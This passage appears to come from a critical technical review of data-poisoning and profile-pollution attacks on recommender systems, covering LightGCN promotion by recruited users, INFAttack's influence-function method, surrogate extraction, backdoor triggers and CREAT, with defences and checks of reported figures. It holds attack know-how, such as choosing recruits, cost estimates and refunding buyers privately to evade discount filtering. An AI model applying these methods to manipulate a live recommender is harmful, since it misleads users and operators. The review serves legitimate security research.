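Wang and colleagues measured success by the "pruned hit number", which is the number of users, excluding those the seller persuaded, whose top-50 list contains the target. They compared their attack with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of users: at random, by the length of their histories, or by how highly the model already scored the target for them. The table gives results for the larger budgets, each averaged over 30 targets.

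| Dataset | Target's popularity percentile | Edits | Attack, model not retrained | Attack, model retrained | Best simpler method, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 10th | 12 | 117.6 | 47.9 | 11.6 |
| Gowalla | 30th | 10 | 106.3 | 49.5 | 15.9 |
| Gowalla | 50th | 8 | 87.7 | 46.6 | 19.0 |
| Yelp2018 | 10th | 25 | 140.8 | 48.5 | 6.6 |
| Yelp2018 | 30th | 21 | 106.7 | 35.2 | 9.9 |
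| Yelp2018 | 50th | 16 | 75.0 | 25.8 | 11.9 |

The published version includes results from retrained models only for the smaller budgets, where the attack reached 23.4 users with 7 edits on Gowalla and 23.1 users with 17 edits on Yelp2018. The preprint has the retrained-model results for the larger budgets.

Only the retrained figures measure data poisoning. In the other test, the model keeps the starting lists it learned from clean data, and the new links change only how it combines those lists. When the operator retrains on the altered log, every starting list can change, but the seller chose the links to suit the old lists. Retraining reduced the attack's reach by 47% to 67% in the six cases above.

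Random selection, by contrast, did better with retraining. With 12 edits on Gowalla, it reached 0.5 users without retraining and 11.6 with it. A random new link probably does little in a model that isn't retrained on it, and may even do harm, because every additional link reduces the weight of the target's existing ones. When the model is retrained, each new interaction adds BPR comparisons that favour the target, and the target's starting list moves towards people who chose it. The best simpler method without retraining was to pick the users for whom the target already scored highest, which reached 15.6 users. On Gowalla, the attack reached 7.5 times as many users as the best alternative without retraining, but only about 4 times as many with it. On Yelp2018, the ratio stayed at just over 7.

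The higher figures could still matter for a while on a live service if the operator recalculates the layers with new links between retrainings. The service would then produce something like the first result until the next retraining, and something like the second afterwards. Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* that LightGCN makes recommendations from lists of numbers calculated in advance, so a new link has no effect until someone recalculates them.

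After retraining, the target was in the top 50 for 47.9 Gowalla users, which is about 0.16% of the total, or four for each person persuaded. On Yelp2018 the ratio was about two to one. A list of 50 is longer than most screens show, but the top-10 results cover only models that were not retrained. With 7 edits, the target reached the top ten of 18.3 Gowalla users. The corresponding results for Yelp2018 look inconsistent, since the target appeared in more top-20 lists (70.6) than top-50 lists (60.6) with the same budget. The two tests may have used different random targets, or the attack may have chosen different users when it aimed at shorter lists. In either case, the gap is large enough that small differences in these results shouldn't be given much weight.

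The figures also include any hits the targets would have had without an attack, and the tables don't report that baseline. This matters most for targets of middling popularity. On Gowalla, such a target had 14.9 hits after three randomly chosen users were recruited and the model was retrained, but it probably had many of those hits already. Promoted targets did reach more people than ordinary items with the same number of interactions, which is better evidence that the choice of users matters.

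Wang and colleagues retrained with the same settings, presumably including the random seed. A real operator's next run would differ in ways the seller can't foresee, as the comparisons between seeds on Foursquare data showed. Averaging over 30 targets reduces this variation, but a seller has only one product to promote and could do much better or worse than the average.

### Unfamiliar models and unchanged accuracy

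In the black-box tests, the seller plans the attack on one LightGCN model and the service uses another. Wang and colleagues built three versions of the service's model, with two or three layers and embeddings of 64 or 128 numbers. They trained each version from a different seed, for 200 passes through the data instead of 1,000. The attack clearly outperformed the simpler methods on all three.

The seller's ignorance is mild, since they still have the complete interaction graph and know that the service uses LightGCN. NIST's definitions would make the setting gray-box. The victim models also appear to have been trained on clean data and given the new links afterwards. If so, the test shows that the choice of users carries over between similar models, but not that it would still work if a different model were trained with those links. An attack on matrix factorisation or a sequential recommender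 would be a harder test.

Overall accuracy barely changed. With 12 edits on Gowalla, the main model's precision, recall and ranking quality stayed the same to three decimal places. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack would be hard to detect. However, 12 interactions are about 0.001% of the log, so they probably could not have changed overall accuracy much. An operator who watches individual items would notice more, since the target's interaction count roughly doubles.

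The experiments include no attack with fake accounts, so they can't show that persuading 12 people works better than, for example, registering the 299 accounts that the 1% convention would allow. A direct comparison is possible. Wang and colleagues say that the existing injection attacks were built for matrix factorisation and don't apply to graph models, but these attacks produce ordinary rows of data, which any recommender can train on. Xie and colleagues later used LightGCN as a surrogate for planning fake accounts.

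### What the seller must know

To calculate the derivatives, the seller needs everyone's interactions and a trained model. Researchers often assume that attackers have both. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, a 2022 paper on detecting fraudulent users, cites Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. This assumption is sensible for testing a defence, but it isn't evidence that real sellers have this information.

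Like some other attacks, this one requires the full log of interactions. An attacker is more likely to have that log for a service with public reviews, such as Yelp, than for an ordinary shopping site, where a seller sees little beyond its own orders.

The seller also has to reach the people it has chosen. A crawler collects usernames, but the seller needs contact details to send a voucher, and it often has none for people who have never bought from it. The company that runs the platform does have them. *RecMax* (Goyal and Lakshmanan, 2012) proposed that platforms could sell this as a service, choosing the best people to receive a client's free samples. The paper mentions Amazon's Vine programme, which invites highly ranked reviewers to review new products. If the platform chooses the recipients itself, the seller needs neither the graph nor the contact details, but the scheme is then a form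 of advertising rather than an attack on the platform.

Some interactions are also harder to buy than others. An interaction on Gowalla is a visit to a place, so a café voucher is useful only to people who can get there. The calculation does not account for geography, but it may still tend to select people nearby, because people who have visited the same places often live near each other.

### Who makes a good recruit

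*RecMax* posed much the same problem ten years earlier for star ratings. A company gives free samples to a set of "seed" users to maximise the number of people to whom the recommender then suggests the product. This count excludes the seeds, as the pruned hit number does. Goyal and Lakshmanan proved that for two common kinds of recommender, no efficient method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best choice of seeds unless P = NP.

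Their simulated campaigns reached far more people than the attack on LightGCN. On MovieLens-1M, 20 randomly chosen seeds got a film recommended to 636 of the 6,040 users. The recommender in that test ranked films by predicted star rating, and each simulated seed gave the new film the average of their own highest 20% of ratings. A film with only a few ratings, all high, can rise quickly in such a system. The number of recruits an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the type of recommender, and results for LightGCN may not hold for others.

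In both studies, the most active users were worse recruits than random ones. On LightGCN, recruiting the 12 Gowalla users with the longest histories gave the target 1.7 hits after retraining, compared with 11.6 for 12 random users. In the *RecMax* experiments on Yahoo music ratings, 500 random seeds reached 3,719 of 10,000 users, while the 500 most active reached 132. The square roots in LightGCN's averaging formula explain its result, but the Yahoo recommender compared users directly and had no such formula, so the cause there must be different.

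Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Who Are the Best Adopters?*, found the same pattern in simulated free trials. They gave promoted items to 5% of users, about 47 people on MovieLens-100K. On average, an item was exposed to 0.14 users when they chose the most active users, 4.7 when they chose at random, and 11.6 when they chose the least active. A reinforcement learning system, which learned whom to choose by trying users and observing the resulting exposure, reached 138. But the test was easy because the promoted items were popular films from which the researchers had removed most of the interactions, and they competed with a random tenth of the catalogue.

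This is awkward for a seller because people who rarely use a service are probably the least likely to notice an offer on it.

Recruiting more users does not always increase the target item's exposure. When Wang, Gao and colleagues chose adopters at random and increased their number, exposure rose to a peak and then fell. They suggest that the extra interactions no longer matched people's real tastes. When Goyal and Lakshmanan chose the MovieLens users who gave the highest ratings as seeds, hits also fell, from 5,215 with 700 seeds to 5,008 with 1,000. This was mostly because seeds are not counted as hits. With 1,000 seeds, only 5,040 other users remained, and 99% of them received the recommendation, up from 98% with 700 seeds.

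### Whether the chosen users would agree

Wang, Liu and Shen assume that every user they select accepts the offer. The two studies of free samples simulated acceptance instead of measuring it. Wang, Gao and colleagues cite a marketing survey in which about 63% of people tended to buy products they had tried, but that figure doesn't measure how many people accept a trial.

The results for the two budgets give a rough idea of how much refusals would reduce the target's reach. If a seller on Gowalla approached 12 people and seven agreed, the target should reach about as many users as it did with seven edits (23.4 after retraining). This estimate is slightly high, because the experiment used the best seven users, while the seven who agreed could be any of the 12. It is still twice what 12 random users achieved when all of them agreed. If only one person in ten agreed, the seller would have to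 approach about 120 people to get 12 recruits, and most of those recruits would come from well below the top of the ranking.

The experiments suggest that a seller would lose most of the attack's advantage by recruiting people who already seem to like the product, although they should be easier to persuade. Recruiting the 12 Gowalla users with the highest predicted scores for the target gained it only 9.6 hits after retraining, fewer than recruiting 12 random users. Part of the reason may be that the users most likely to be reached no longer count as people reached once they are recruited.

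Implicit feedback makes the seller's task easier in one respect: in 0/1 data, a purchase counts as a 1 even if the buyer hated the product, so a recruit only has to redeem the voucher. With explicit ratings, a disappointed reviewer harms the product, so Wang, Gao and colleagues filter out people who are unlikely to rate it above 3.5 out of 5. The seller also doesn't have to pay people who would gladly help for free, such as an artist's fans.

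If each voucher costs $20, recruiting 12 carefully chosen Gowalla users costs $240, or about $5 for each of the 47.9 additional users who had the target in their top 50. With 12 random users, the cost would be about $21 per person. On Yelp2018, the 25 vouchers come to $10 per person reached, compared with about $76 for the best simpler method. Choosing recruits carefully saves a lot of money, but even $5 is expensive for a single place in a long list, unless the place lasts or the first few customers attract others. Wang, Gao and colleagues say an advert on Taobao's home page costs more than $20,000 a day, which would pay for at least 1,000 such vouchers, but the advert would reach a vastly larger audience.

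These calculations also assume that the effect doesn't depend on the size of the service. On a platform with 100 million users, 12 edits would reach 160,000 people if they still reached 0.16% of users, which would make the attack very effective for so little effort. If they still reached only 48 people, the attack would hardly be worth attempting. Gowalla and Yelp2018 are too close in size to show which is more likely. The averaging formula suggests the smaller figure, because a link's weight depends on the histories at its two ends and not on the total number of users, and 12 people share items with a limited number of others.

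If the seller issues vouchers through the platform's checkout, the platform knows which purchases were discounted and can leave them out of the training data or give them less weight, a defence it lacks against stolen accounts. A seller could avoid this by refunding buyers privately, because the log would then show ordinary full-price purchases by genuine customers.

### Later attacks on existing links

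Boratto and colleagues used a similar technique in 2024 to make recommenders unfair instead of promoting an item. Their hypothetical attacker wants to damage a company's reputation by making its system serve one group, such as women or older users, worse than another. The attack calculates which links between existing users and items to add or delete to widen the gap fastest. They tried it on three graph models, LightGCN, NGCF and GCMC, with data on films, music and insurance.

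The measure squares the gap between groups of users, so its percentage increases overstate how much the gap widened. On MovieLens-1M, the measure rose by more than 1,000% for LightGCN's precision, which means the gap became more than 3 times as wide. On the insurance data, some increases exceeded 10,000%, which means those gaps became more than 10 times as wide, but that dataset is very small, with 346 users and 20 products. The attacker could see the test data and had no fixed limit on the number of edits, although the method favoured using fewer.

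Boratto and colleagues found that deleting links increased unfairness more reliably than adding them. The deleted links often belonged to the group the system already served worse. A seller with vouchers can't delete links, so this attack would require access to the service's stored graph. The researchers kept the models' parameters fixed because retraining for 108 attacks at many stages would have taken too long. Retraining removed about half or more of the effect of the larger promotion attacks on LightGCN, so it could also shrink the effects on unfairness.

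Other recent attacks on graph recommenders have gone back to using fake accounts. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a single fake user, linked to the items the attacker wants to promote, which is easier than getting 12 strangers to cooperate. In 99% of cases, the target item reached at least half of the users the attacker had chosen. This result can't be compared directly with the pruned hit number, because it is a share of a chosen group, while the pruned hit number is a count across everyone on the service except the recruits.

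## Adding items to every user's history

Du, Chen and colleagues describe INFAttack in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*. It appends one or two items to every user's history before the recommender trains, whereas the attack on LightGCN changed the interactions of at most 25 users. Du and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model completely, and justify this by citing Yue and colleagues, who in 2021 copied sequential recommenders without access to their internals.

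### Copying a recommender by following its suggestions

The 2021 surrogate was trained on synthetic histories. Each history started with one random item, and each later item came from the victim model's 100 highest-ranked recommendations at that step. The training loss has the same form as FINEST's, except that its second term compares the recommended items with random ones.

Yue and colleagues allowed the attacker 5,000 invented histories, but the attacker needs a new recommendation list after every item. With histories of 200 items, as on MovieLens-1M, that is about a million lists, about as many as the dataset has real interactions.

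They measured how well the surrogate copied the victim by counting the items that appeared in both models' top ten when each ranked 101 candidates. For NARM, a recurrent network with an attention mechanism, the average was 7.5 on MovieLens-1M and 4.3 on a much sparser dataset of Amazon beauty products. For BERT4Rec on the beauty data, it was 2.9. These figures are for an attacker who knows which type of model to copy.

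### Two attacks planned on the copy

The first attack, profile pollution without retraining, appends items to one user's history. To choose each item, the attacker temporarily appends the target, calculates which change to the target's list of numbers would most raise its score, and finds the ten real items closest to the result. The attacker then tests all ten on the surrogate and keeps the best. Yue and colleagues appended ten items per user on MovieLens-1M and two per user on the other datasets. Attacks on NARM planned with the surrogate were 95% as effective as those planned with the real model on MovieLens-1M, but only 56% as effective on the beauty data.

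The second attack poisons the training data by adding fake accounts, equal in number to 1% of the real ones. Each fake history alternates between target items and items that seem unrelated to them, so that the model, when retrained, learns to predict a target after almost any item.

The table compares the two attacks on SASRec, a model that predicts a user's next item by weighing the earlier ones. The figures are NDCG@10 scores averaged over users. A user's score is 1 if the target item is first in the list, 0.63 if it is second, 0.29 if it is tenth, and 0 if it is lower.

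| Dataset | Target's popularity | No attack | Items appended, no retraining | Fake accounts, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Top 20% | 0.217 | 0.981 | 0.351 |
| MovieLens-1M | Middle | 0.034 | 0.876 | 0.067 |
| MovieLens-1M | Bottom 20% | 0.008 | 0.760 | 0.032 |
| Amazon beauty | Top 20% | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.477 |
| Amazon beauty | Middle | 0.030 | 0.556 | 0.309 |
| Amazon beauty | Bottom 20% | 0.009 | 0.557 | 0.235 |

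Appending items had a much larger effect on SASRec than poisoning with fake accounts did, especially on MovieLens-1M. The comparison is somewhat unfair to poisoning, because the fake accounts promoted 25 targets at once. Poisoning did better in a few cases, such as unpopular beauty products on NARM, where it reached 0.086 and appending items reached 0.001.

Neither attack poisons the model through real histories. Yue and colleagues did not test training a model on real histories that contain the appended items, which is the case INFAttack addresses.

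### Estimating an edit's effect without retraining

INFAttack uses an influence function to avoid retraining the model for every candidate item. An influence function is a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning, and Fang and colleagues used it in 2020 to find influential users for their fake-account attack.

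Suppose there are $M$ users, $x_v$ is the history of user $v$, and $L(x_v; \theta)$ is the training loss on that history with parameters $\theta$. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss. The attacker wants to replace user $u$'s history $x_u$ with $x'_u$, which has one extra item at the end. To make the replacement gradual, add a term with a small weight $\epsilon$:

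$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{v} L(x_v;\theta) + \epsilon\,\big[L(x'_u;\theta) - L(x_u;\theta)\big].$$

This is the original training loss when $\epsilon = 0$. When $\epsilon = 1/M$, the original history cancels out and the altered one takes its place. Let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ be the parameters that minimise the new loss.

At a minimum, the gradient, which is the list of slopes with one entry for each parameter, is zero. This must stay true as $\epsilon$ grows, so the parameters have to move just enough to cancel the new term. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives

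$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + g = 0, \qquad g = \nabla L(x'_u;\hat\theta) - \nabla L(x_u;\hat\theta).$$

$g$ is the difference between the gradients for the altered and original histories. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move. Solving for the parameters' movement gives $-H^{-1}g$. For gradient differences of the same size, the parameters move farther in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

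The attacker also has a loss, $A(\theta)$. It adds up $-\log p$ over all users, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the target as a user's next item. A lower $A$ is better for the attacker. By the chain rule, the influence of the edit is

$$I = \frac{dA}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g,$$

and the whole replacement changes $A$ by about $I/M$.

This saves work because $\nabla A(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}$ is the same for every candidate edit. The attacker calculates it once, then needs only $g$ and one inner product for each candidate. Even calculating it once would take too much computation if the attacker had to write out $H$, which has a row and a column for every model parameter. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product step by step from randomly sampled training examples, and Du and colleagues do the same.

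The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction from it. Neural recommenders don't meet this condition, so Du and colleagues add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ to make $H$ invertible. The attack worked best with $\lambda$ at about 0.005 or 0.01 and less well with smaller or larger values.

### One item for each user

INFAttack scores every item in the catalogue as an addition to each user's history and keeps one item per user. To add a second item, it repeats the process with the lengthened histories.

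Du and colleagues call this method greedy because it considers one user at a time and ignores combinations. In a single round, the greedy choice is still optimal within the approximation, because the estimated effects of edits to different users add up, so the best item for each user separately is also the best combination. The real weakness is the approximation, since all the estimates come from the model trained on clean data. Replacing one history in MovieLens-1M has a small weight of 1/6,040, but replacing all 6,040 has a total weight of 1, as much as the whole original dataset.

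In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested such sums by removing groups of up to 25% of the training data. The predicted effects ranked the groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but their sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. Those tests used logistic regression, which does have a single minimum. INFAttack alters every training sequence of a neural network, which is far from the conditions tested, and Su and colleagues say the estimates become less accurate as models get deeper. Du and colleagues did not compare their predicted influences with the actual changes after retraining.

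Influence functions can still help choose edits when the changes are small. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues used them to make small changes to existing training data. On a photograph dataset, altering 0.2% of the data could match the effect of inserting explicit poison examples.

It is also easy to underestimate how much computation the search takes. MovieLens-1M has 3,416 films, so each round requires a separate gradient for each of 20.6 million candidate histories. Steam, a dataset of video games with 334,289 users and 12,012 games, requires four billion. Du and colleagues report no running times, but at 1,000 gradients per second, one round on Steam would take 46 days.

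### An error in the sign

A lower $A$ is better for the attacker, so a helpful edit has a negative influence. Du and colleagues define influence as the same derivative but describe a higher value as more helpful. Their algorithm ignores the sign and picks the item whose influence has the largest absolute value.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the attacker's loss has a slope of 0.6, and the Hessian is 2. One candidate item has $g = 0.5$, so its influence is $-0.6 \times 0.5 / 2 = -0.15$, which helps the attacker. Another has $g = -0.8$ and an influence of $+0.24$, which makes the target less likely to appear. The published rule picks the second item because 0.24 is larger than 0.15.

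The stopping rule has a related problem. The algorithm stops adding items to a history if the highest influence is below zero. With the derivative as written, that happens exactly when every candidate would help the attacker. Reversing the sign in the definition would fix the stopping rule but not the use of absolute values. With the sign unchanged, a correct algorithm would pick the item with the lowest influence and stop if that influence was not negative. INFAttack did promote its targets in the experiments, so the code may not have these errors.

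### Reported results

Du and colleagues tested four sequential models on five datasets, with 15 randomly chosen targets. They added two items per user on MovieLens-1M and one on Steam and the beauty data. The table gives their results for SASRec. Target recall means the target's hit ratio, and the ordinary hit rate is the same measure for the item each user actually chose next.

| Dataset | Target recall, clean | Target recall, attacked | Ordinary hit rate, clean | Ordinary hit rate, attacked |
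|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.135 | 0.487 | 0.663 | 0.604 |
| Steam | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.378 | 0.323 |
| Amazon beauty | 0.103 | 0.432 | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.164 | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.234 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.714 | 0.658 |

The attack's effect depended heavily on the choice of item. When a variant added random items instead, target recall for SASRec on MovieLens-1M was 0.137, almost the same as without an attack.

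The recall of 0.487 was probably measured by ranking each target against a sample of about 100 other items, as in the 2021 experiments by Yue and colleagues. Chance alone would put an item in the top ten of such a sample about 10% of the time. The clean figure for 15 random films was 13.5%, whereas an average film in the full catalogue of 3,416 can appear in only 0.3% of top-ten lists. Reaching the top ten of a sample means ranking in roughly the top tenth of the catalogue, or about 340th on MovieLens-1M, so the recall does not mean that nearly half of users would see the target in a real top ten.

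*A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) reports that SASRec's ordinary recall on MovieLens-20M was 0.658 against sampled items and 0.144 against the full catalogue. The drop for a promoted target could be smaller or larger.

### Clean or polluted histories

The appended items can promote the target through training, which is poisoning, or through the history that the model reads when it makes a recommendation. Separating the two requires four tests:

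| | Original histories at test time | Altered histories at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | No attack | Profile pollution without retraining |
| Model trained on altered data | Poisoning alone | Both effects together |

Du and colleagues' equations describe poisoning alone, since $A$ uses each user's original history. Su and colleagues define success the same way. But Du and colleagues never state which histories they used in the experiments, and the results for the older attacks in the same table suggest that at least some results came from altered histories.

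Many of those results match figures from the 2022 paper by Yue and colleagues, who tested on "the polluted profiles" without retraining on them. For Locker, a variant of BERT4Rec, all 30 figures for the clean model and two older attacks are identical in both papers. For BERT4Rec, the same figures appear in both, but with the LastFM and MovieLens-20M columns swapped. Du and colleagues probably took these results from the earlier paper. If they did, the results measure profile pollution without retraining.

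The weakest of the older attacks, which adds random items and the target to users' histories, supports the same conclusion. If it added the target to every MovieLens-1M history before training, no film in the dataset would have more viewers, and a retrained model should recommend the target widely. Yet the attack's target recall on SASRec was 0.148, only slightly above the 0.135 without an attack. Su and colleagues tested a similar random attack in a setting designed around retraining, and on MovieLens-20M it raised the target's hit ratio with NARM from 2% to 21%.

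The increase from 0.135 to 0.487 is not a reliable measure of the effect of adding items to the training data. If INFAttack's figures also come from altered histories, an unknown part of the gain, perhaps most of it, is not poisoning. If they come from original histories after retraining, the gain is poisoning, but the comparison with the older attacks is invalid because those were tested differently. The SASRec figures for MovieLens-1M differ from the 2022 ones, so Du and colleagues may have run that case themselves, but that doesn't show which histories they used.

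The loss of ordinary accuracy is just as uncertain. The clean hit rates for SASRec and BERT4Rec match those in *BERT4Rec* (2019), the paper that introduced that model, on all four datasets the two papers share. One of these is the beauty data, which had 40,226 users in the 2019 version and 22,363 in the version used for INFAttack. Such different datasets are unlikely to give the same results to three decimal places for both models, so these figures also look borrowed. The fall from 0.663 to 0.604 may then partly reflect a change of setup. Yue and colleagues reported 0.790 for an unattacked SASRec on MovieLens-1M in 2022, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

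### Unpopular targets

Du and colleagues say INFAttack is effective for both popular and unpopular items. They tested it on five targets from the most popular 20% of items, five from the least popular 20%, and five from the middle. For SASRec on MovieLens-1M, NDCG@10 rose from 0.217 to 0.931 for popular targets, from 0.034 to 0.189 for the middle group, and from 0.008 to 0.121 for unpopular ones.

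That last result is the exception. In the other 19 combinations of model and dataset, unpopular targets ended at 0.014 or less, and in six the score did not change to three decimal places. If the test used about 100 sampled items, a target placed at random would score 0.045, so these targets still ranked worse after the attack than they would have at random.

INFAttack usually did at least as well as the older attacks on these unpopular targets, but only because the older attacks had almost no effect. Its weakness on them is a serious limitation, since a seller with an unpopular product has the most reason to attack. The Gowalla attack, by comparison, worked on targets at the 10th percentile of popularity even after retraining.

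### A small edit for each user, a large one for the log

Even one or two additions per user can amount to many interactions, because the attacker changes every user's history. The log grows by the number of additions per user divided by the average history length. On MovieLens-1M, where the 6,040 users have 165 interactions on average, two additions per user make 12,080 in total and enlarge the log by 1.2%. On the beauty data, where the 22,363 users have only nine on average, one addition per user enlarges it by 11%.

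| Dataset | Users | Additions per user | Total additions | Increase in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 2 | 12,080 | 1.2% |
| Steam | 334,289 | 1 | 334,289 | 7.7% |
| Amazon beauty | 22,363 | 1 | 22,363 | 11% |

The increase is even larger relative to the model's training data. The researchers held out the last two items of each history for validation and testing, which leaves about seven training items per user in the beauty data. After the attack, roughly one training item in eight is false.

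Under the usual 1% convention, a fake-account attack increases the interaction log by 1%. INFAttack adds slightly more than that on MovieLens-1M and about 11 times as much on the beauty data. It also has to add items to every real user's history, which a fake-account attack does not do.

On LastFM, one added item per user can be a much larger share of the model's input than of the log. Users have 9,739 plays on average, so one addition each would increase the log by only 0.01%. But in the 2022 experiments, Yue and colleagues limited the models to 50 items per history on that dataset. A false item at the end would then be one of 50 in the model's input, and sequential models often give recent items the most weight.

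Du and colleagues also tried adding six and ten items per user on MovieLens-1M, which raised the targets further but also lowered ordinary accuracy further. They did not test altering only some users' histories, which would have been more useful for judging a real attack.

### Reaching everyone before training starts

The attacker needs write access to every user's history, which Du and colleagues suggest malware could provide. The VKontakte extensions, one of the larger documented cases, had installations equal to about 0.08% of the network's users. The same share of MovieLens-1M's users would be five people, with ten items added to their histories in total. Someone who can alter every history probably has access to the service's database and could promote an item in simpler ways.

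The most obvious approach is to add the target item itself to every user's history, but if the service doesn't recommend items that users already have, it won't recommend the target to anyone. INFAttack doesn't exclude the target from the items it can add.

The attacker must also be able to read the full training data, both to score additions to each user's history and to estimate the Hessian. Model extraction gives the attacker a model that behaves somewhat like the original and a set of invented histories, but no real user's history. Malware on every user's device could collect the real histories, so this requirement adds little difficulty for an attacker who can already add items to every user's history.

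The assumption that the attacker knows the model is the easier one to relax, but nobody has tested INFAttack on an extracted copy. A surrogate that shares three to seven of its top ten items with the victim may have quite different second derivatives. Even with the exact model, the formula estimates how the current parameters would shift if the data changed slightly. An operator who retrains from a new random starting point may get quite different parameters, as the comparisons between seeds showed. The estimate fits better if the operator continues training from the previous parameters.

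Finally, Du and colleagues assume that the attacker finishes before training begins. The attacker chooses each item for the end of a particular history, but people keep using the service while the attack runs. If a user watches three more films before the next training run, the false item is no longer last and the calculation no longer matches that user's history. If the service retrains every day, the attacker has less than a day to read every history, score millions or billions of candidates, and add the chosen items.

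## Replacing items in selected users' histories

In 2022 Yue and colleagues described two defences and an attack that replaces items in users' histories. The attack alters only the history given as input to an already trained sequential recommender, so it changes one user's recommendations at a time. CREAT, which Su and colleagues posted in November 2025, replaces items in training histories instead, so it can also affect users whose histories the attacker did not change.

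### Swapping an item for a similar one

The attacker in the 2022 paper knows the model's parameters and can read the user's history. The attacker may replace two films on MovieLens-1M, where the model takes up to 200 films per user as input, and one item on the other datasets. Each new item must also resemble the one it replaces. The model represents items as vectors, and the vectors for the two items must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Because this similarity is calculated from the model's vectors, a person reading the titles might still find the swap odd.

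To choose which position in the history to replace, the attacker calculates how much a small change in the numbers representing each item would affect the target's score, and picks the item with the largest effect. The attacker then shifts that item's numbers in the direction that helps the target and, among the real items that pass the similarity test, chooses the one closest to the result as the replacement.

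Swapping one item per history in the Amazon beauty data raised the targets' hit ratio in NARM from 0.125 to 0.420. Yue and colleagues also tried an untargeted version of the attack, which only tries to make the recommendations worse. On MovieLens-1M, two swaps per history cut the share of users whose real next film was in NARM's top ten from 81.5% to 32.6%. As with INFAttack, these figures probably come from ranking each item against only about 100 others.

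### Training a model to tolerate swaps

Both defences alter the histories during training so that the model depends less on any exact item. Dirichlet neighbourhood sampling first lists each item's neighbours, which are the items that would pass the similarity test, and the neighbours of those neighbours. It then replaces about half of the items in each training history with random blends of their neighbours' numbers. The model still has to predict the real next item.

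Adversarial training searches for the most harmful blend instead of using a random one. It starts with a weight of 1 on the original item and 0 on every other item, then changes the weights in three steps to increase the model's error. After each step, it sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The model trains on both the blended and original histories.

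Yue and colleagues measured how much each defence reduced the change in NDCG@10 caused by an attack. Against untargeted attacks, adversarial training reduced it by 34.4% on average and neighbourhood sampling by 28.5%. Against promotion attacks, adversarial training reduced it by 27.0% for the most popular third of targets, 58.2% for the middle third and 73.8% for the least popular third. The paper's introduction mentions reductions of over 50%, which matches only the averages for the middle and least popular thirds. Ordinary accuracy changed little. NARM's average NDCG@10 fell from 0.601 to 0.576, and the other three models' averages changed by less than 0.01.

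These defences address only part of the problem if the attacker alters training data. When a sequential model trains on a history, it uses each item to help predict later ones, but it also learns to predict most of the items themselves. If an attacker puts the target item into a training history, the model learns to predict the target at that point, even if the defence blurs the earlier items.

### How CREAT chooses a position

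CREAT always inserts the target item itself. The attacker needs to know the model's design and loss function, or to have a surrogate. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is

$$\max_{\mathcal{S}'} \ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u} \mathrm{hit}(t;\, x_u, \theta^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{x \,\in\, (\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \,\cup\, \mathcal{S}'} L(x;\theta),$$

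with at most $K$ replacements in any history. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all training histories, $\mathcal{S}$ contains the ones the attacker can alter, and $\mathcal{S}'$ contains their altered versions. The hit is 1 if target $t$ appears in the list for user $u$, whose history is $x_u$, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm takes $\mathcal{S}$ as given. It therefore decides where in a history to put the target but not whose history to alter, which was the main decision in the attack on LightGCN.

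To avoid retraining the recommender for every set of edits, CREAT uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that picks which positions in a history to edit. The network tries a group of edits and becomes more likely to repeat those that score above the group's average. The scores are based on the existing recommender's representations of the histories, and they don't measure the target item's exposure after retraining.

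One reward is higher when the target is unlike the items before and after it. Training on these histories is meant to teach the model to recommend the target to users it would not otherwise have suited. This reward is nearly the opposite of the similarity rule in the 2022 attack.

A second reward is for placing the target in varied contexts. The inserted target divides a history into stretches, and the reward is higher when these stretches differ more. For two stretches with cosine similarity $c$, it equals $\log(1-c^2)$, which is −1.66 when $c$ is 0.9 and −0.01 when $c$ is 0.1. Because the reward compares stretches within one history, it does not help spread the target across different kinds of users.

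The network first learns from these two rewards alone. Su and colleagues then add a constraint to keep each altered history close to the original. They compare the two histories both in full and in short windows of consecutive items, using optimal transport, a measure of how far one set of points must move to match another. This distance may not exceed the average for the current group of candidate edits plus a multiple of their spread. An edit therefore passes if it is not much more conspicuous than the other candidates. The limit is not fixed, and it is not based on how much genuine histories vary.

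The published formula for the constraint also appears to have its sign reversed. It defines the consistency reward as the negative of the distance and requires that reward to stay below the limit, which would favour larger distances. The released code may be correct.

### Results after retraining

The table shows HR@10 for target items of medium popularity. The "popular items" attack mixes the target with popular filler items. SSLAttack is an adapted poisoning attack that generates its data with a neural network.

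| Dataset | Model | No attack | Best other attack | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.0174 | 0.1069 (SSLAttack) | 0.1428 |
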